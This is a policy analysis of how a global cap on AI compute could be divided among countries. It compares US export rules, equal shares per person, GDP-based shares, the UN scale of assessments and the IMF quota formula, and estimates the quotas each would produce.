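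Deliveries were much smaller. In July Kessler told Congress that exports of H200s had been "minimal" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 by mid-August. Beijing was issuing its own import licences case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, adds that each company's American allowance was understood to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

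In November Nvidia disclosed that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its latest quarter. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that the company had since stopped shipping them and left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecast. At $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved. That is hard to reconcile with the 600,000 H200s that Reuters reported waiting in Hong Kong the same month, so the true volume is uncertain. Judging by the sales figure, the 50% limit probably never held shipments back, and Beijing's import policy and then Nvidia's own decision mattered more.

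### Limits set by one supplier

The United States could issue both rules without a treaty because its jurisdiction covers most advanced chips, wherever they are made. It chose the tiers, the numbers and the ratio, and the 120 or so middle-tier countries had no vote on their allotments. China was more involved. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes the H200 scheme as an agreement negotiated by the United States and China, although Technopolis News credits Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang with brokering it. Under both accounts, the volume limit was a condition in a US regulation, which the bureau could change on its own.

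A supplier's power is also limited. Neither rule counted Huawei chips, so a middle-tier country could in principle have filled its allotment with American chips and then bought Chinese ones. The framework discouraged this by requiring companies approved for the larger allowance to end their reliance on advanced Chinese chips. As Chinese manufacturers improve, more buyers will be able to refuse that condition, and China has already turned away chips that the United States is willing to sell.

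Governments that joined a treaty would presumably want a say over its quotas and more permanence than these rules offered. The framework lasted four months, and Nvidia's licensed sales to China stopped about ten months after the H200 rule took effect. But the framework's bookkeeping might be worth keeping. The bureau required a purchase order with each licence application, converted the chips into TPP and planned to publish a running total for every country. A treaty body could do the same if Chinese manufacturers also reported their sales.

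## Equal shares per person

The American export rules gave India and Malta the same allotment. Under a per-person rule, countries would instead get the same amount of compute for each resident:

qᵢ = (Pᵢ ÷ P) × C,

where Pᵢ is the country's population, P is the world's population and C is the cap. With 8.23 billion people and the example cap of 20 million H100e, every country would get about 2,430 H100e per million people, or one for every 412 residents. The table compares the resulting quotas with what each group has now.

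| Group | Share (%) | Quota (million H100e) | Holdings (million H100e) | Quota ÷ holdings | Holdings per million people (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.2 | 0.84 | 14.4 | 0.06 | 41,500 |
| China | 17.2 | 3.44 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1,400 |
| European Union | 5.5 | 1.10 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1,800 |
| India | 17.8 | 3.56 | 0.2 | 17.8 | 140 |
| Rest of the world | 55.3 | 11.06 | 2.6 | 4.3 | 570 |

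The United States would have to give up 13.6 million H100e, or 94% of its compute. The remainder would be less than the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee. India would gain the most relative to what it has, with a quota nearly 18 times its holdings. That multiple rests on the table's rough assumption that India has 200,000 H100e, and the true figure may be higher. Introl's *India's GPU Infrastructure Revolution*, a blog post from a company that sells data-centre services, estimates that India has more than 80,000 AI chips. If each is worth about one H100e, India's quota would be about 44 times its holdings.

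Some countries in the last row would lose heavily. The United Arab Emirates, with about 11 million residents, would get fewer than 28,000 H100e, although its preliminary 2025 deal with the United States covered up to 500,000 chips a year.

These figures assume that the cap equals the stock. If the cap stayed at 20 million while the stock was 50 million, China would also have to cut its compute by about 31% and the EU by 45%. India could still increase its compute sevenfold.

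### Agarwal and Narain's argument about emissions

The per-person rule is best known from climate policy. Agarwal and Narain (1991) argued for it in *Global warming in an unequal world*, written at the Centre for Science and Environment, a research and campaign group in Delhi. They were replying to the World Resources Institute (WRI) in Washington, which had concluded that developing countries caused nearly half of global warming.

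The dispute was about oceans, forests and other natural sinks, which absorb part of what the world emits. WRI credited this absorption to countries in proportion to their emissions, according to Down To Earth's *Debate renewed on blame for global warming*. If a country emits Eᵢ, the world emits E and the sinks absorb A, its net emissions under this method are

Eᵢ − A × (Eᵢ ÷ E).

The largest emitters therefore received the largest credits, which is grandfathering applied to the atmosphere. Agarwal and Narain divided the credits by population instead:

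Eᵢ − A × (Pᵢ ÷ P).

China's share of responsibility fell from 6.4% to 0.57%, and the developed countries' share rose from 52.6% to 67%, according to the copy of the article on the India Environment Portal. More accurate deforestation figures raised the developed countries' share further, to 78.5%. So most of China's responsibility had depended on which countries got credit for the sinks. Agarwal and Narain also called for tradeable permits, so that low emitters could sell their unused permits.

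India adopted per-person entitlements as its position in the climate negotiations. At Kyoto in 1997, India, China and the African countries argued that any emissions trading should start from these entitlements. Some rich countries accepted the principle as a distant goal. France's president, Jacques Chirac, endorsed the convergence of per-person emissions in 2000, as did Germany's chancellor, Angela Merkel, in 2007. Neither country offered to accept an immediate per-person limit.

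The United States never accepted population as a basis for emissions limits. *Carbon colonialism* (Green 2001) reported that President George W. Bush opposed the Kyoto Protocol in 2001 because it exempted 80% of the world. A per-person rule would have removed that exemption by giving every country a limit, but it would also have required far larger American cuts or large payments to countries with spare permits. Kulionis and colleagues note that equal per-person shares would put heavy demands on many high-income countries.

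Governments never used equal per-person shares to set national emission limits, largely because they never divided a worldwide total. The Kyoto Protocol left developing countries without limits, and the 2015 Paris Agreement let each government choose its own target. Per-person emissions also seemed unlikely to become equal without such a rule. A WRI expert quoted in India Environment Portal's *Sharing the air* thought they would probably not become equal even in the 22nd century, partly because developing countries' populations were growing.

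A worldwide compute cap would force governments to decide how to divide it, but equal shares per person would probably be even harder to agree on for compute than for emissions, because compute is much more concentrated. Green cites a Dutch environment minister's estimate that per-person emissions were 20 times higher in advanced industrial countries than in the Third World. The United States has about 300 times as much compute per person as India.

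### Could countries use their quotas?

The main practical objection is that much of the compute would sit idle. If the United States switched off its excess chips and no other country added any, the world would be running 6.4 million H100e, less than a third of the cap. To use the rest of the cap, other countries would need somewhere to house the chips.

The EU should manage this easily. Europe 2031 forecasts that Europe as a whole will have about 2 gigawatts (GW) of AI data centres by the end of 2026, and the EU's quota would need between 0.7 and 1.5 GW. The lower figure comes from The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), which reports that 15 million H100e need over 10 GW, or about 0.7 kilowatts each. The higher figure assumes every chip is an H100, which draws 0.7 kilowatts by itself and about twice that with its server and cooling.

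India and Africa have similar populations and would get similar quotas, but they start from very different positions.

| | India | Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Population (billion) | 1.46 | 1.55 |
| Quota (million H100e) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Power needed (GW) | 2.4 to 5.0 | 2.5 to 5.3 |
| Average electricity supply (GW, approximate) | 200 | 100 |
| Capacity of all data centres (GW, approximate) | 1.5 | 0.5 |

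India has enough electricity for its quota, which would need at most 2.5% of the country's total supply. But it would need at least one and a half times its present data-centre capacity for AI alone. Europe 2031 lists three announced Indian projects, of 3, 1 and 1 GW, which would be enough if companies built them all.

The government's own programme is far smaller. The IndiaAI Mission offers more than 38,000 chips at ₹65 (roughly 70 US cents) an hour, according to India's Press Information Bureau (2026). In February 2026 the government promised another 20,000 within weeks, according to Odisha TV's *India to add 20,000 GPUs to strengthen its position* (2026). Together, these 58,000 chips would be less than 2% of India's quota. Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission* reported that the programme had installed about half of the 34,333 chips approved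 in its first two rounds.

India would need about 3.4 million more H100e to fill its quota. At $25,000 per H100, the price in Emberson's data, they would cost $84 billion, which is about 2% of India's annual GDP and about 70 times the budget of the IndiaAI Mission. India could lower the cost to $32 billion by buying AMD's MI300X, which the same data price at $12,500 for about 1.3 H100e. Buildings, power and cooling might add $22 billion to $47 billion, at a typical $10 million per megawatt. India might pay less for chips if American owners were selling 13.6 million H100e at the same time.

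Time may be a bigger problem than money. A large data centre commonly takes two or three years to plan and build. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. If the same held in India, a year's delay to all the new capacity would cost $11 billion to $24 billion. The paper ranks India fifth among the countries it compares as places to build, and calculates that India would rise to second if its projects took a year less. This suggests that India could fill its quota within several years if it built faster.

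Africa is much further from using its quota. ITU reports that the continent has almost no computing hubs. Shikoh Gitau, who runs a Kenyan technology company, told an AI summit session in Delhi that Africa needs 2.5 million GPU-hours a year and has access to about 5% of that, according to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026). A GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour, so about 285 chips running all year would provide 2.5 million. Africa's quota would provide about 33 billion a year, roughly 13,000 times the need Gitau described.

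Gitau's estimate is probably far below what Africans would use if compute were cheap and plentiful. It probably also leaves out most of the foreign compute already used to answer their chatbot questions. But even if the estimate were a hundred times higher, more than 99% of the quota would be idle.

Nigeria could have difficulty using an equal per-person share. Its quota would be about 580,000 H100e, which would need 0.4 to 0.8 GW, and the national grid usually delivers only 4 to 5 GW to more than 230 million people. Nigeria ranks highest on Gitau's index of demand for compute because it has many internet users and strong online commerce, but its power supply and institutions make investment difficult.

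Chips alone would not solve the problem either. Martin Tisné, founder of the public-interest AI organisation Current AI, warned at the same session of "white elephant" data centres that are underused because they lack local data, suitable models or skilled staff. Vilas Dhar, who heads a technology foundation, asked whether developing countries should put compute ahead of basic needs such as energy.

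### Leasing, hosting abroad and phasing in

Many countries could not soon use their quotas at home, but that alone does not justify giving them smaller ones, because a quota can be valuable to a country with no data centres.

A country could lease its unused quota. For example, an American company could keep its chips running in Texas and pay India to count them against India's quota. At an invented price of $1,000 per H100e a year, India could earn up to $3.4 billion a year, about three times the whole budget of its AI programme. Nigeria could earn up to $580 million a year, which it could spend on its grid. This would largely answer Dhar's question, since a government could choose electricity over compute and still benefit from its quota.

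If countries leased out all their spare quota, the chips could stay where they are and none would sit idle. The United States would then depend on leases for 94% of its compute. The US government would probably consider that a serious security risk, especially if China could outbid it for the leases or persuade the owners not to renew them. Long leases would reduce the risk, but they would also make the owners wait longer to use their own quota.

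Hosting abroad would give people in poorer countries computing power instead of money. A Kenyan university could run its models on chips in Finland that count against Kenya's quota. This requires an exception if the treaty otherwise counts chips by location. Gitau described negotiations with the Italian branch of the UN Development Programme for 1.5 million GPU-hours, which is 60% of Africa's annual need by her measure.

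Shaun Seow, who heads an alliance of Asian philanthropies, argued at the Delhi session that delays of 50 to 100 milliseconds make it impractical for distant countries such as India and Indonesia to share compute. Such delays matter for robots or live speech, but hardly at all for training a model or for a chatbot that takes several seconds to answer. Laws that require companies to process data within the country are a greater obstacle, though governments can change them. American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, according to ITU, so users of compute hosted abroad would mostly depend on those companies.

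A third option is to phase the quotas in. A country would receive its full entitlement but could use it only as its data centres opened, and current holders would keep the unused part until then. A treaty body might judge when a country is ready by using an index like Gitau's, which measures readiness for AI investment and covers power, skills and governance. A treaty could also move all countries' shares gradually towards equality, which is a kind of blended formula.

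But phasing in would give present holders a reason to slow the newcomers down. The United States could keep using India's idle quota for longer by delaying chip exports to India. Charging holders for the idle quota they use would weaken that motive and compensate the countries that are waiting. Phasing in would then work much like leasing, which is easier to defend than having poor countries lend their quota to rich ones for free.

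### Which population figure to use

Negotiators could base quotas on population in a fixed year or update the figures over time. Kulionis and colleagues note that they could also use projected future population. The choice matters little at first but a great deal over decades. The UN projects that by 2050 China's population will fall from 1.42 billion to 1.26 billion, while Africa's will rise from 1.55 billion to about 2.5 billion. If the cap stayed at 20 million H100e and the treaty updated its population figures, China's quota would fall from 3.4 million to 2.6 million H100e by 2050, and Africa's would rise from 3.8 million to 5.1 million.

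Basing quotas on population in a fixed year would avoid rewarding population growth, because people born later would not add to their country's quota. But shares would stop being equal per person as populations changed at different rates. If 2025 figures were still used in 2050, China would have about 1.8 times as much quota per resident as Africa.

Countries would gain little from population growth. Under the example cap, one more resident adds at most 0.0024 H100e to a country's share, worth about $60 at Emberson's price, and no government would try to raise its birth rate for that. The incentive would grow with the cap. In the Plan A scenario, with about 14 billion H100e in 2032, an extra resident would add about 1.6 H100e. Even then, immigration rules would be easier to change than birth rates. Updating the population figures every five or ten years therefore seems better than fixing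 them permanently.

Overcounting is a more realistic danger. India's last completed census was in 2011 and Nigeria's in 2006. If India overstated its population by 1%, it would gain about 29,000 H100e, half as many as the 58,000 chips in its public programme. The UN's population estimates would be safer than figures that governments supply for the allocation. They also draw on national censuses and surveys, but UN demographers check these against births, deaths and migration.

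The UN counts residents rather than citizens, which is the better choice because residents are the ones who use a country's hospitals, universities and companies. A count of citizens would include dual nationals twice and leave out stateless people. It would also cut the Emirates' quota by roughly nine-tenths, because most of its residents are foreigners. Including citizens abroad would raise India's quota by about 1%, before allowing for changes in other countries' counts.

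### Quotas for people, held by governments

Even if each person has an equal moral claim to compute, the treaty would give the quota to their government. North Korea, with about 26 million people, would get roughly 64,000 H100e, four-fifths of the capacity of Huawei's flagship data centre. Its leaders could use all of this quota for the army. A democratic government could also give its whole quota to one company, or lease it out and keep the income.

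A per-person formula cannot divide a quota among companies, so each government would need a second rule. Kulionis and colleagues describe a study of American power generation that first gave the United States a share of the planet's environmental limits based on population, then gave the power industry part of that share based on its contribution to the economy. A government that divided compute this way would favour its largest industries. It could instead offer cheap public chips directly to researchers and small companies, as India does. A treaty could require members to reserve some of their quota for such access, but governments that guard their sovereignty would probably resist.

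## Shares in proportion to GDP

Negotiators could also divide the cap by the size of each country's economy:

qᵢ = (Yᵢ ÷ Y) × C,

where Yᵢ is the country's GDP, Y is the world's GDP and C is the cap. The table applies this to the example cap of 20 million H100e, first at market exchange rates and then at PPP, which adjusts for price differences.

| Group | Market-rate share (%) | Quota (million H100e) | PPP share (%) | Quota (million H100e) | Holdings (million H100e) |
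|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 26.1 | 5.22 | 14.7 | 2.94 | 14.4 |
| China | 16.6 | 3.32 | 19.7 | 3.94 | 2.0 |
| European Union | 18.0 | 3.60 | 14.1 | 2.82 | 0.8 |
| India | 3.5 | 0.70 | 8.5 | 1.70 | 0.2 |
| Rest of the world | 35.8 | 7.16 | 43.0 | 8.60 | 2.6 |

If shares were proportional to GDP, the United States would have to give up 64% of its compute with GDP measured at market exchange rates, or 80% at purchasing power parity (PPP). Either is easier to accept than the 94% it would lose under equal shares per person. At market rates, the American quota is 1.9 million H100e larger than China's, which ranks third, behind the EU's. At PPP, China's quota is a million H100e larger than the American one. India's quota is 2.4 times as large at PPP as at market rates.

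### Market rates or PPP

Chips sell at world prices, so an Indian company pays about as many dollars for an H100 as an American one, even though rents are lower in Delhi. According to the Federal Reserve, world imports of servers, processors and related parts rose to 2.7 times their early 2018 level by the second quarter of 2025, while imports of all goods grew by about a third.

Market-rate GDP is therefore the better measure of what a country can afford. World output in 2025 was about $118 trillion at market rates, according to the April edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026). At $25,000 per H100e, filling the whole cap with no existing chips would cost $500 billion, or 0.42% of world output. Every country would need to spend that same share of a year's GDP to fill its quota if quotas were proportional to market-rate GDP, whereas with PPP shares India would need about 1% and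 the United States 0.24%.

PPP is the better measure of how much activity the compute would serve. The World Bank considers it more appropriate for comparing economies' output and people's material well-being. A hospital in Delhi that scans as many patients as one in Chicago needs about as much compute to read the scans, even if it charges a tenth as much. But PPP also gives full weight to cheap housing and restaurant meals, which need hardly any compute, so it probably overstates demand in poorer countries. Negotiators could combine GDP at PPP with GDP at market exchange rates, as the IMF does in its quota formula.

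Market-rate shares also move with currencies. If the dollar fell 10% against every other currency, the American share would drop from 26.1% to 24.1%, and the United States would lose about 400,000 H100e of quota without any change in its economy. 财联社's *IMF：日本GDP明年或被印度和英国超越，降至全球第六* (2026) reports that the IMF expects Japan to fall from the world's fourth-largest economy to the sixth in 2027, behind India and Britain, and notes the yen's long decline. The three countries would have nearly equal quotas at market rates, but at PPP India's would be about 2.6 times Japan's.

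India has had the same problem. Business Today's *Top 10 global economies in 2026* (2026) warned that India's fall behind Britain in the market-rate ranking did not necessarily mean a weaker economy. India's share of world GDP was 3.5% for 2025 in the IMF's October 2025 figures and 3.2% for 2026 in those published a year later, although its PPP share barely changed. That drop would reduce India's allocation by about 60,000 H100e, roughly the size of its public chip programme.

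GDP figures for the current year are especially unreliable. The October edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) assumes that most exchange rates, adjusted for inflation, will stay at the level they averaged between 31 July and 28 August. Quotas based on such estimates would depend partly on four weeks of currency trading. A treaty should instead use average GDP over several completed years.

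PPP shares are steadier from year to year, but they depend on international price surveys that take place only every few years, and a new survey can change the shares abruptly. In 2007 the World Bank cut its estimate of China's PPP GDP by about 40% after one such survey. A cut of that size today, with other countries' figures unchanged, would lower China's share from 19.7% to 12.8% and put it behind the United States.

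### The case for economic size

The main argument for a GDP rule is that output approximates both the demand for compute and the ability to pay for it. Banks, factories and hospitals all use AI, so a larger economy has more uses for it. The quotas would also be easier to use than per-person ones. With GDP measured at market exchange rates, Nigeria would get about 49,000 H100e, compared with 580,000 under equal shares per person. It would need 35 to 70 megawatts to run them, which even its weak grid could probably supply.

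However, countries' shares of world GDP differ widely from their current shares of compute. The United States has about 12 times as much compute per dollar of output as the EU, partly because European companies use American data centres and partly because so much of the world's AI development takes place in the United States. If AI companies need most of the compute and ordinary businesses need little, a GDP rule would move chips away from their heaviest users. Leasing could return the chips to those users, as it could under a per-person rule.

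Supporters can answer that a GDP rule should not follow the present distribution, because it rewards the size of an economy rather than how quickly its companies built data centres. The EU and India would get several times their holdings although both were slow to build. A government also could not do much to enlarge its quota before the base date. If American GDP were 1% higher, the country's quota would rise by about 38,000 H100e, worth roughly $1 billion, while the extra output itself would be worth about $300 billion.

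Poor countries would lose the most under a GDP rule compared with a per-person rule. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) lists 58 low-income developing countries, which together have 20% of the world's population and 4.5% of its PPP GDP. Their combined quota would be 900,000 H100e under a PPP GDP rule, compared with 4 million under a per-person rule. It would be even smaller if GDP were measured at market exchange rates.

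### How the United Nations adjusts national income

The UN has long divided its budget according to members' incomes, with adjustments that a compute treaty might borrow. The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) sets each member's percentage for 2025 to 2027. It starts from gross national income (GNI), which is GDP plus what residents earn abroad, minus what foreigners earn in the country. GNI gives less weight than GDP to the profits of foreign companies, which matters for countries such as Ireland, whose GDP jumped by about a quarter in 2015, largely because multinationals moved intellectual property there.

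The United Nations scale averages national incomes over three and six years, which smooths out booms and currency swings. It converts incomes at market exchange rates unless these would seriously distort a country's figure. The committee that prepares the scale used inflation-adjusted rates instead for Iran, Lebanon and Venezuela.

Poorer members then get relief. If a country's income per person, y, is below the average for all members, ȳ, the UN reduces the income it counts:

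counted income = Y × [1 − 0.8 × (ȳ − y) ÷ ȳ],

where Y is the country's income after an allowance for foreign debt. India's output per person is about a fifth of the world average, so it gets a reduction of about 64%. That would turn its 3.5% of world output into roughly 1.3%, not far from the 1.106% it actually pays. Richer members cover the difference. The scale also has a floor of 0.001%, a ceiling of 0.01% for the least developed countries and an overall ceiling of 22%, which only the United States reaches.

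The next table shows what would happen if negotiators simply copied these percentages into a compute treaty.

| Group | Market-rate GDP share (%) | UN assessment (%) | Quota at the UN percentage (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 26.1 | 22.0 | 4.40 |
| China | 16.6 | 20.0 | 4.00 |
| European Union | 18.0 | 22.2 | 4.44 |
| India | 3.5 | 1.1 | 0.22 |
| Rest of the world | 35.8 | 34.7 | 6.93 |

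The UN is dividing a bill, so a smaller percentage helps a country. In a compute treaty, the same reduction would leave poor countries with a smaller compute allowance. India would get barely more compute than it has now. Bangladesh, which pays the 0.01% maximum for the least developed countries, would get 2,000 H100e instead of about 77,000. To favour poor countries, negotiators would have to change the minus sign in the formula to a plus. India's share would then be about 5.8%, before they scaled all the shares to total 100%.

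The ceiling and floor on UN dues would also benefit different countries if they applied to compute. The United States pressed the UN to lower the ceiling from 25% to 22% in 2000, but a 22% ceiling on compute would reduce its allocation by 820,000 H100e. The floor makes Tuvalu pay about 20 times its share of world output. The same floor on compute would guarantee it 200 H100e instead of about 10.

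A country pays lower UN dues if it looks poor, but would get more compute under a GDP treaty if it looked rich. India, for example, would want its income measured at market exchange rates for UN dues and at purchasing power parity (PPP) for compute. A treaty could charge countries more for exaggerating by basing inspection fees on the same GDP figures that set the quotas, though the fees would probably be far smaller than the value of the extra quota.

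### When compute raises GDP

If the treaty updates its GDP figures, a country that built data centres early regains part of its advantage, because compute raises its GDP and a higher GDP gives it a larger share of the cap. The size of this effect depends on how much AI adds to the economy and how long the gains last.

Suppose two countries, A and B, would each produce 100 without AI, and that a country's output rises by 20% multiplied by its share of the world's compute. Before the treaty, A has 75% of the compute and B has 25%, so A produces 115 and B produces 105. If the first quotas are set in proportion to GDP, A gets 115 ÷ 220, or 52.3%. It would have got 50% if the two countries had started with equal compute.

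The quotas then change what each country produces before the next revision. If compute raises output only while a country has it, A produces 110.5 and B produces 109.5, and most of A's advantage disappears. If the gains are permanent and compound, A produces 127 and B produces 115, and A's share grows.

| A's share (%) | Temporary gains | Permanent gains |
|---|---|---|
| First quotas | 52.3 | 52.3 |
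| First revision | 50.2 | 52.5 |
| Second revision | 50.0 | 52.7 |

In both cases A loses most of its original lead over B, whereas a rule based on existing holdings would preserve all of it. But A's share would grow if AI transformed the economy. If having all the world's compute doubled a country's output in each period, and the gains were permanent, A's share would rise from 58% at first to 61% after the first revision and 64% after the second. A GDP rule therefore corrects an early lead well only while AI accounts for a modest part of output. Fixing the GDP figures permanently would stop this feedback between quotas and GDP, but the quotas would then ignore the growth of countries such as India. Revising the quotas regularly, using a multi-year average of GDP, would slow the feedback.

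So far AI's effect on GDP shares looks modest. The IMF expects the American economy to grow 2.3% in 2026, partly because of technology investment, and the world economy to grow 3.1% (耿 and 刘, 2026, *IMF上调2026年世界经济增长预期至3.1%*). The United States has 72% of the chips, yet its share of world PPP GDP is still falling slowly, though it might be falling faster without AI.

Building data centres also adds to GDP before anyone uses them, because national accounts include investment, but they subtract imports. If India builds a $10 billion site with $7 billion of imported chips and $3 billion of local construction, its GDP rises by about $3 billion that year. At market exchange rates, each extra $1 billion of GDP adds about 170 H100e to its quota, so India gains roughly 500. Under a rule based on holdings, the site's 280,000 H100e of chips would have raised its quota by nearly that much. A GDP rule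 therefore gives countries little reason to buy chips early to get a larger quota.

Countries that make AI hardware gain more GDP from the AI boom than countries that import it. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) finds that demand for AI is lifting economies integrated into the technology supply chain. Under a GDP-based formula, Taiwan and South Korea could therefore earn larger quotas by selling chips to other countries.

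### Revised and disputed national accounts

GDP is an estimate, and a revision sometimes changes it by more than several years of economic growth would. Nigeria's recent revision raised its 2019 GDP by 40.8%, the IMF reports, because officials counted digital businesses and informal work that earlier figures had missed. At market exchange rates, a revision of that size accounts for about 14,000 of Nigeria's 49,000 H100e. The new figure is probably more accurate, but a treaty would have to specify whether a revision changes quotas immediately, at the next review or retroactively.

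The IMF lacks usable GDP figures for some countries. It does not monitor Cuba or North Korea, which are not members, and its database has no figures for Syria after 2010 or Eritrea after 2019. A treaty could use the UN's estimates for these countries, since the UN has to assess every member's dues.

China's accounts matter far more, and economists disagree about them. *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Chen, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) concluded that official figures overstated growth by about 1.7 percentage points a year between 2008 and 2016. Local governments supply much of the data, and their officials have had career reasons to report high growth. The national statistics bureau corrects the local figures, but the paper compared them with tax records and found that the corrections had become too small after 2008. Rhodium Group, a New York research firm, estimated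 growth in 2024 at 2.4 to 2.8%, about half the official 5%.

Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin reached nearly the opposite result in *China's GDP Growth May Be Understated* (2017). They used satellite images of night lights to decide how much weight to give other signs of economic activity, and found that growth might have been higher than officially reported. In *Are Chinese Growth and Inflation Statistics Too Smooth?* (2016), Nakamura, Steinsson and Liu estimated growth from household spending, since families spend a smaller share of their budget on food as they grow richer. They found that official figures understated growth in the 1990s and overstated it in the 2000s. Such errors partly cancel out over time and matter less for the size of the economy than for any single year's growth.

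Even the estimate by Chen and colleagues would not radically change the quotas. If the overstatement they found carried through fully to the present size of the economy, China's GDP would be about 14% too high. Correcting it would lower China's quota at market rates by about 360,000 H100e, to just under 3 million. The choice between market rates and PPP makes a larger difference, 620,000 H100e. At PPP, China would still have a larger quota than the United States after the correction.

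A treaty would give every government, including China's, a new reason to exaggerate its GDP. Adding 1% to China's reported GDP would bring it about 28,000 H100e at market rates, worth some $700 million, and unlike buying chips, it would cost almost nothing. Inspectors can count chips in a building but can't measure GDP directly, so other governments would have to rely on checks such as tax records, electricity use and trading partners' customs data. Competent economists using such checks on China have reached very different estimates.

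## The IMF quota formula as a template

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that run short of foreign currency, has the best-known formula for ranking nearly every country by a combination of GDP and other measures. Each of the IMF's 191 members has a quota in special drawing rights (SDRs), the fund's unit of account. The American quota is SDR 83 billion, or about $111 billion at the exchange rate the IMF used in December 2023.

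An IMF quota fixes what a member must contribute, provides most of its votes, guides how much it can borrow and determines its share when the IMF issues new SDRs to all members (IMF 2026, *Diriyah Guiding Principles*). A new member pays its quota in full, up to a quarter in SDRs or a major currency and the rest in its own currency, according to an IMF explanation reprinted in Beijing Review (2010).

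Each IMF member gets one vote per SDR 100,000 of quota, plus 1,452 basic votes. Ethiopia's quota of SDR 300.7 million gives it 3,007 votes, and the basic votes raise its share from 0.06% of quotas to 0.09% of votes (Yaregal, 2026, *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November*). Because every member gets the same number of basic votes, the United States has 17.4% of quotas but only 16.5% of votes.

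A member can normally borrow up to twice its quota in a year and six times its quota in total. The IMF makes exceptions, and Ethiopia's current programme is about eight and a half times its quota.

### The 2008 formula

The present formula dates from 2008 and replaced five older, more complicated ones. Back in July 2003 the IMF's executive directors had broadly supported a simpler version with at most four variables, as an IMF paper records. The formula starts with a weighted average:

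raw share = 0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves.

Each variable is the country's percentage of the world total.

- GDP is a three-year average, 60% at market exchange rates and 40% at PPP.
- Openness is everything a country pays to and receives from the rest of the world for goods, services, income and transfers, averaged over five years.
- Variability measures how far its foreign receipts and net capital flows swing around their trend over 13 years.
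- Reserves are the foreign currency, gold and similar assets that its government or central bank holds.

The IMF then compresses the results, which reduces the differences between large and small members. It raises each raw share to the power 0.95 and divides by the sum of all the compressed shares, so that the total is 100% again:

calculated share = (raw share)^0.95 ÷ sum of (raw share)^0.95 over all members.

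If a large economy has a raw share of 20% (0.2) and a tiny one has 0.001% (0.00001), raising these shares to the power 0.95 gives about 0.217 and 0.0000178. Every share grows at this step because all of them are below one, and across the IMF's membership they add up to roughly 1.2. Dividing by 1.2 gives the large economy 18.1% and the tiny one 0.0015%, so the large economy's share shrinks by about a tenth and the tiny one's grows by almost half. Compression helps members with raw shares below about 2.6%, which is nearly all of them, at the expense of the few above it.

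But it does not help small countries much in absolute terms. Under a cap of 20 million H100e, the tiny country would go from 200 H100e to about 300, while the large one would lose almost 400,000.

### Calculated and actual shares

The IMF calls the formula's output a calculated quota share. A member's actual share is often quite different. The table compares the two for the United States, China, India and the three largest EU economies. The calculated shares are rough estimates, rounded to the nearest half a percentage point and based on economic data up to 2023, the last year in the IMF (2025) quota database. Variability is the least certain of the formula's inputs.

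| Member | Actual share (%) | Calculated share (%, estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.4 | 15 |
| China | 6.4 | 14 |
| Germany | 5.6 | 5 |
| France | 4.2 | 3 |
| Italy | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| India | 2.8 | 3.5 |

China's actual share is less than half of what the formula gives it, and slightly smaller than Japan's. The United States has more than its calculated share, but the Atlantic Council points out that both its actual and calculated shares are well below its 21% of world GDP on the blended measure. The formula gives the United States a lower share because it trades little for its size and holds few reserves, which it hardly needs because it issues the main reserve currency.

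Applying the formula in full would not help developing countries generally. By the Atlantic Council's figures, Latin America's share would fall from 8.1% to 6.55% and Africa's from 5.25% to 3.93%. *The IMF's 17th General Review of Quotas Needs a New Formula*, from Boston University's Global Development Policy Center, also concludes that the formula does not strengthen emerging and developing economies as a group and endangers the voice of the poorest members. Applying it in full would also undermine the American veto and nearly give China one.

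The veto explains much of the gap. The most important decisions, including changes to quotas, need 85% of the votes, so a member with more than 15% can block them alone. Because of the basic votes, a member needs a quota share of about 15.8% to do this. The United States has more than that today but would have less if its quota matched its calculated share. China's calculated share is also not far below 15.8%.

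### A guide to bargaining

The formula has never bound the IMF's members, and its history suggests that it was not meant to. Raymond Mikesell, the US Treasury economist who wrote the first version in 1943, later recalled that his superior, Harry Dexter White, wanted a formula based on gold, national income and trade. It had to give the United States a quota of about $2.9 billion, Britain about half as much, the Soviet Union a little less than Britain and China somewhat less again. Mikesell tried different weights until the results roughly matched these targets.

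The rules also protect what members already have. The IMF cannot change a member's quota without that member's consent, so it cannot simply take two points from Europe and give them to China. It can only raise the total and give some members more of the increase than others. If total quotas grow by a fraction g and the formula decides who gets the whole increase, a member's new share is

(a + g × c) ÷ (1 + g),

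where a is its actual share and c its calculated share. With a 50% increase, China would move from 6.4% to about 8.9% and the United States from 17.4% to about 16.6%. The United States would keep its veto, with 15.7% of the votes. It would probably lose it after a third increase of the same kind.

Members rarely agree to go even that far. The IMF must review quotas at least every five years. For the Fifteenth General Review, its staff modelled increases in total quotas of 50, 75 and 100%. The IMF's *Fifteenth General Review of Quotas* also examined limits on how far any member's share could be diluted. The review ended in 2020 with no increase.

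The Sixteenth General Review ended on 15 December 2023 with an agreement to raise every member's quota by 50%, a total increase of SDR 238.6 billion, or $320 billion (IMF, 2023). This would leave each member's share unchanged. Members also agreed to reduce the credit lines that some of them provide to the IMF, so that it would depend more on quotas and less on borrowing.

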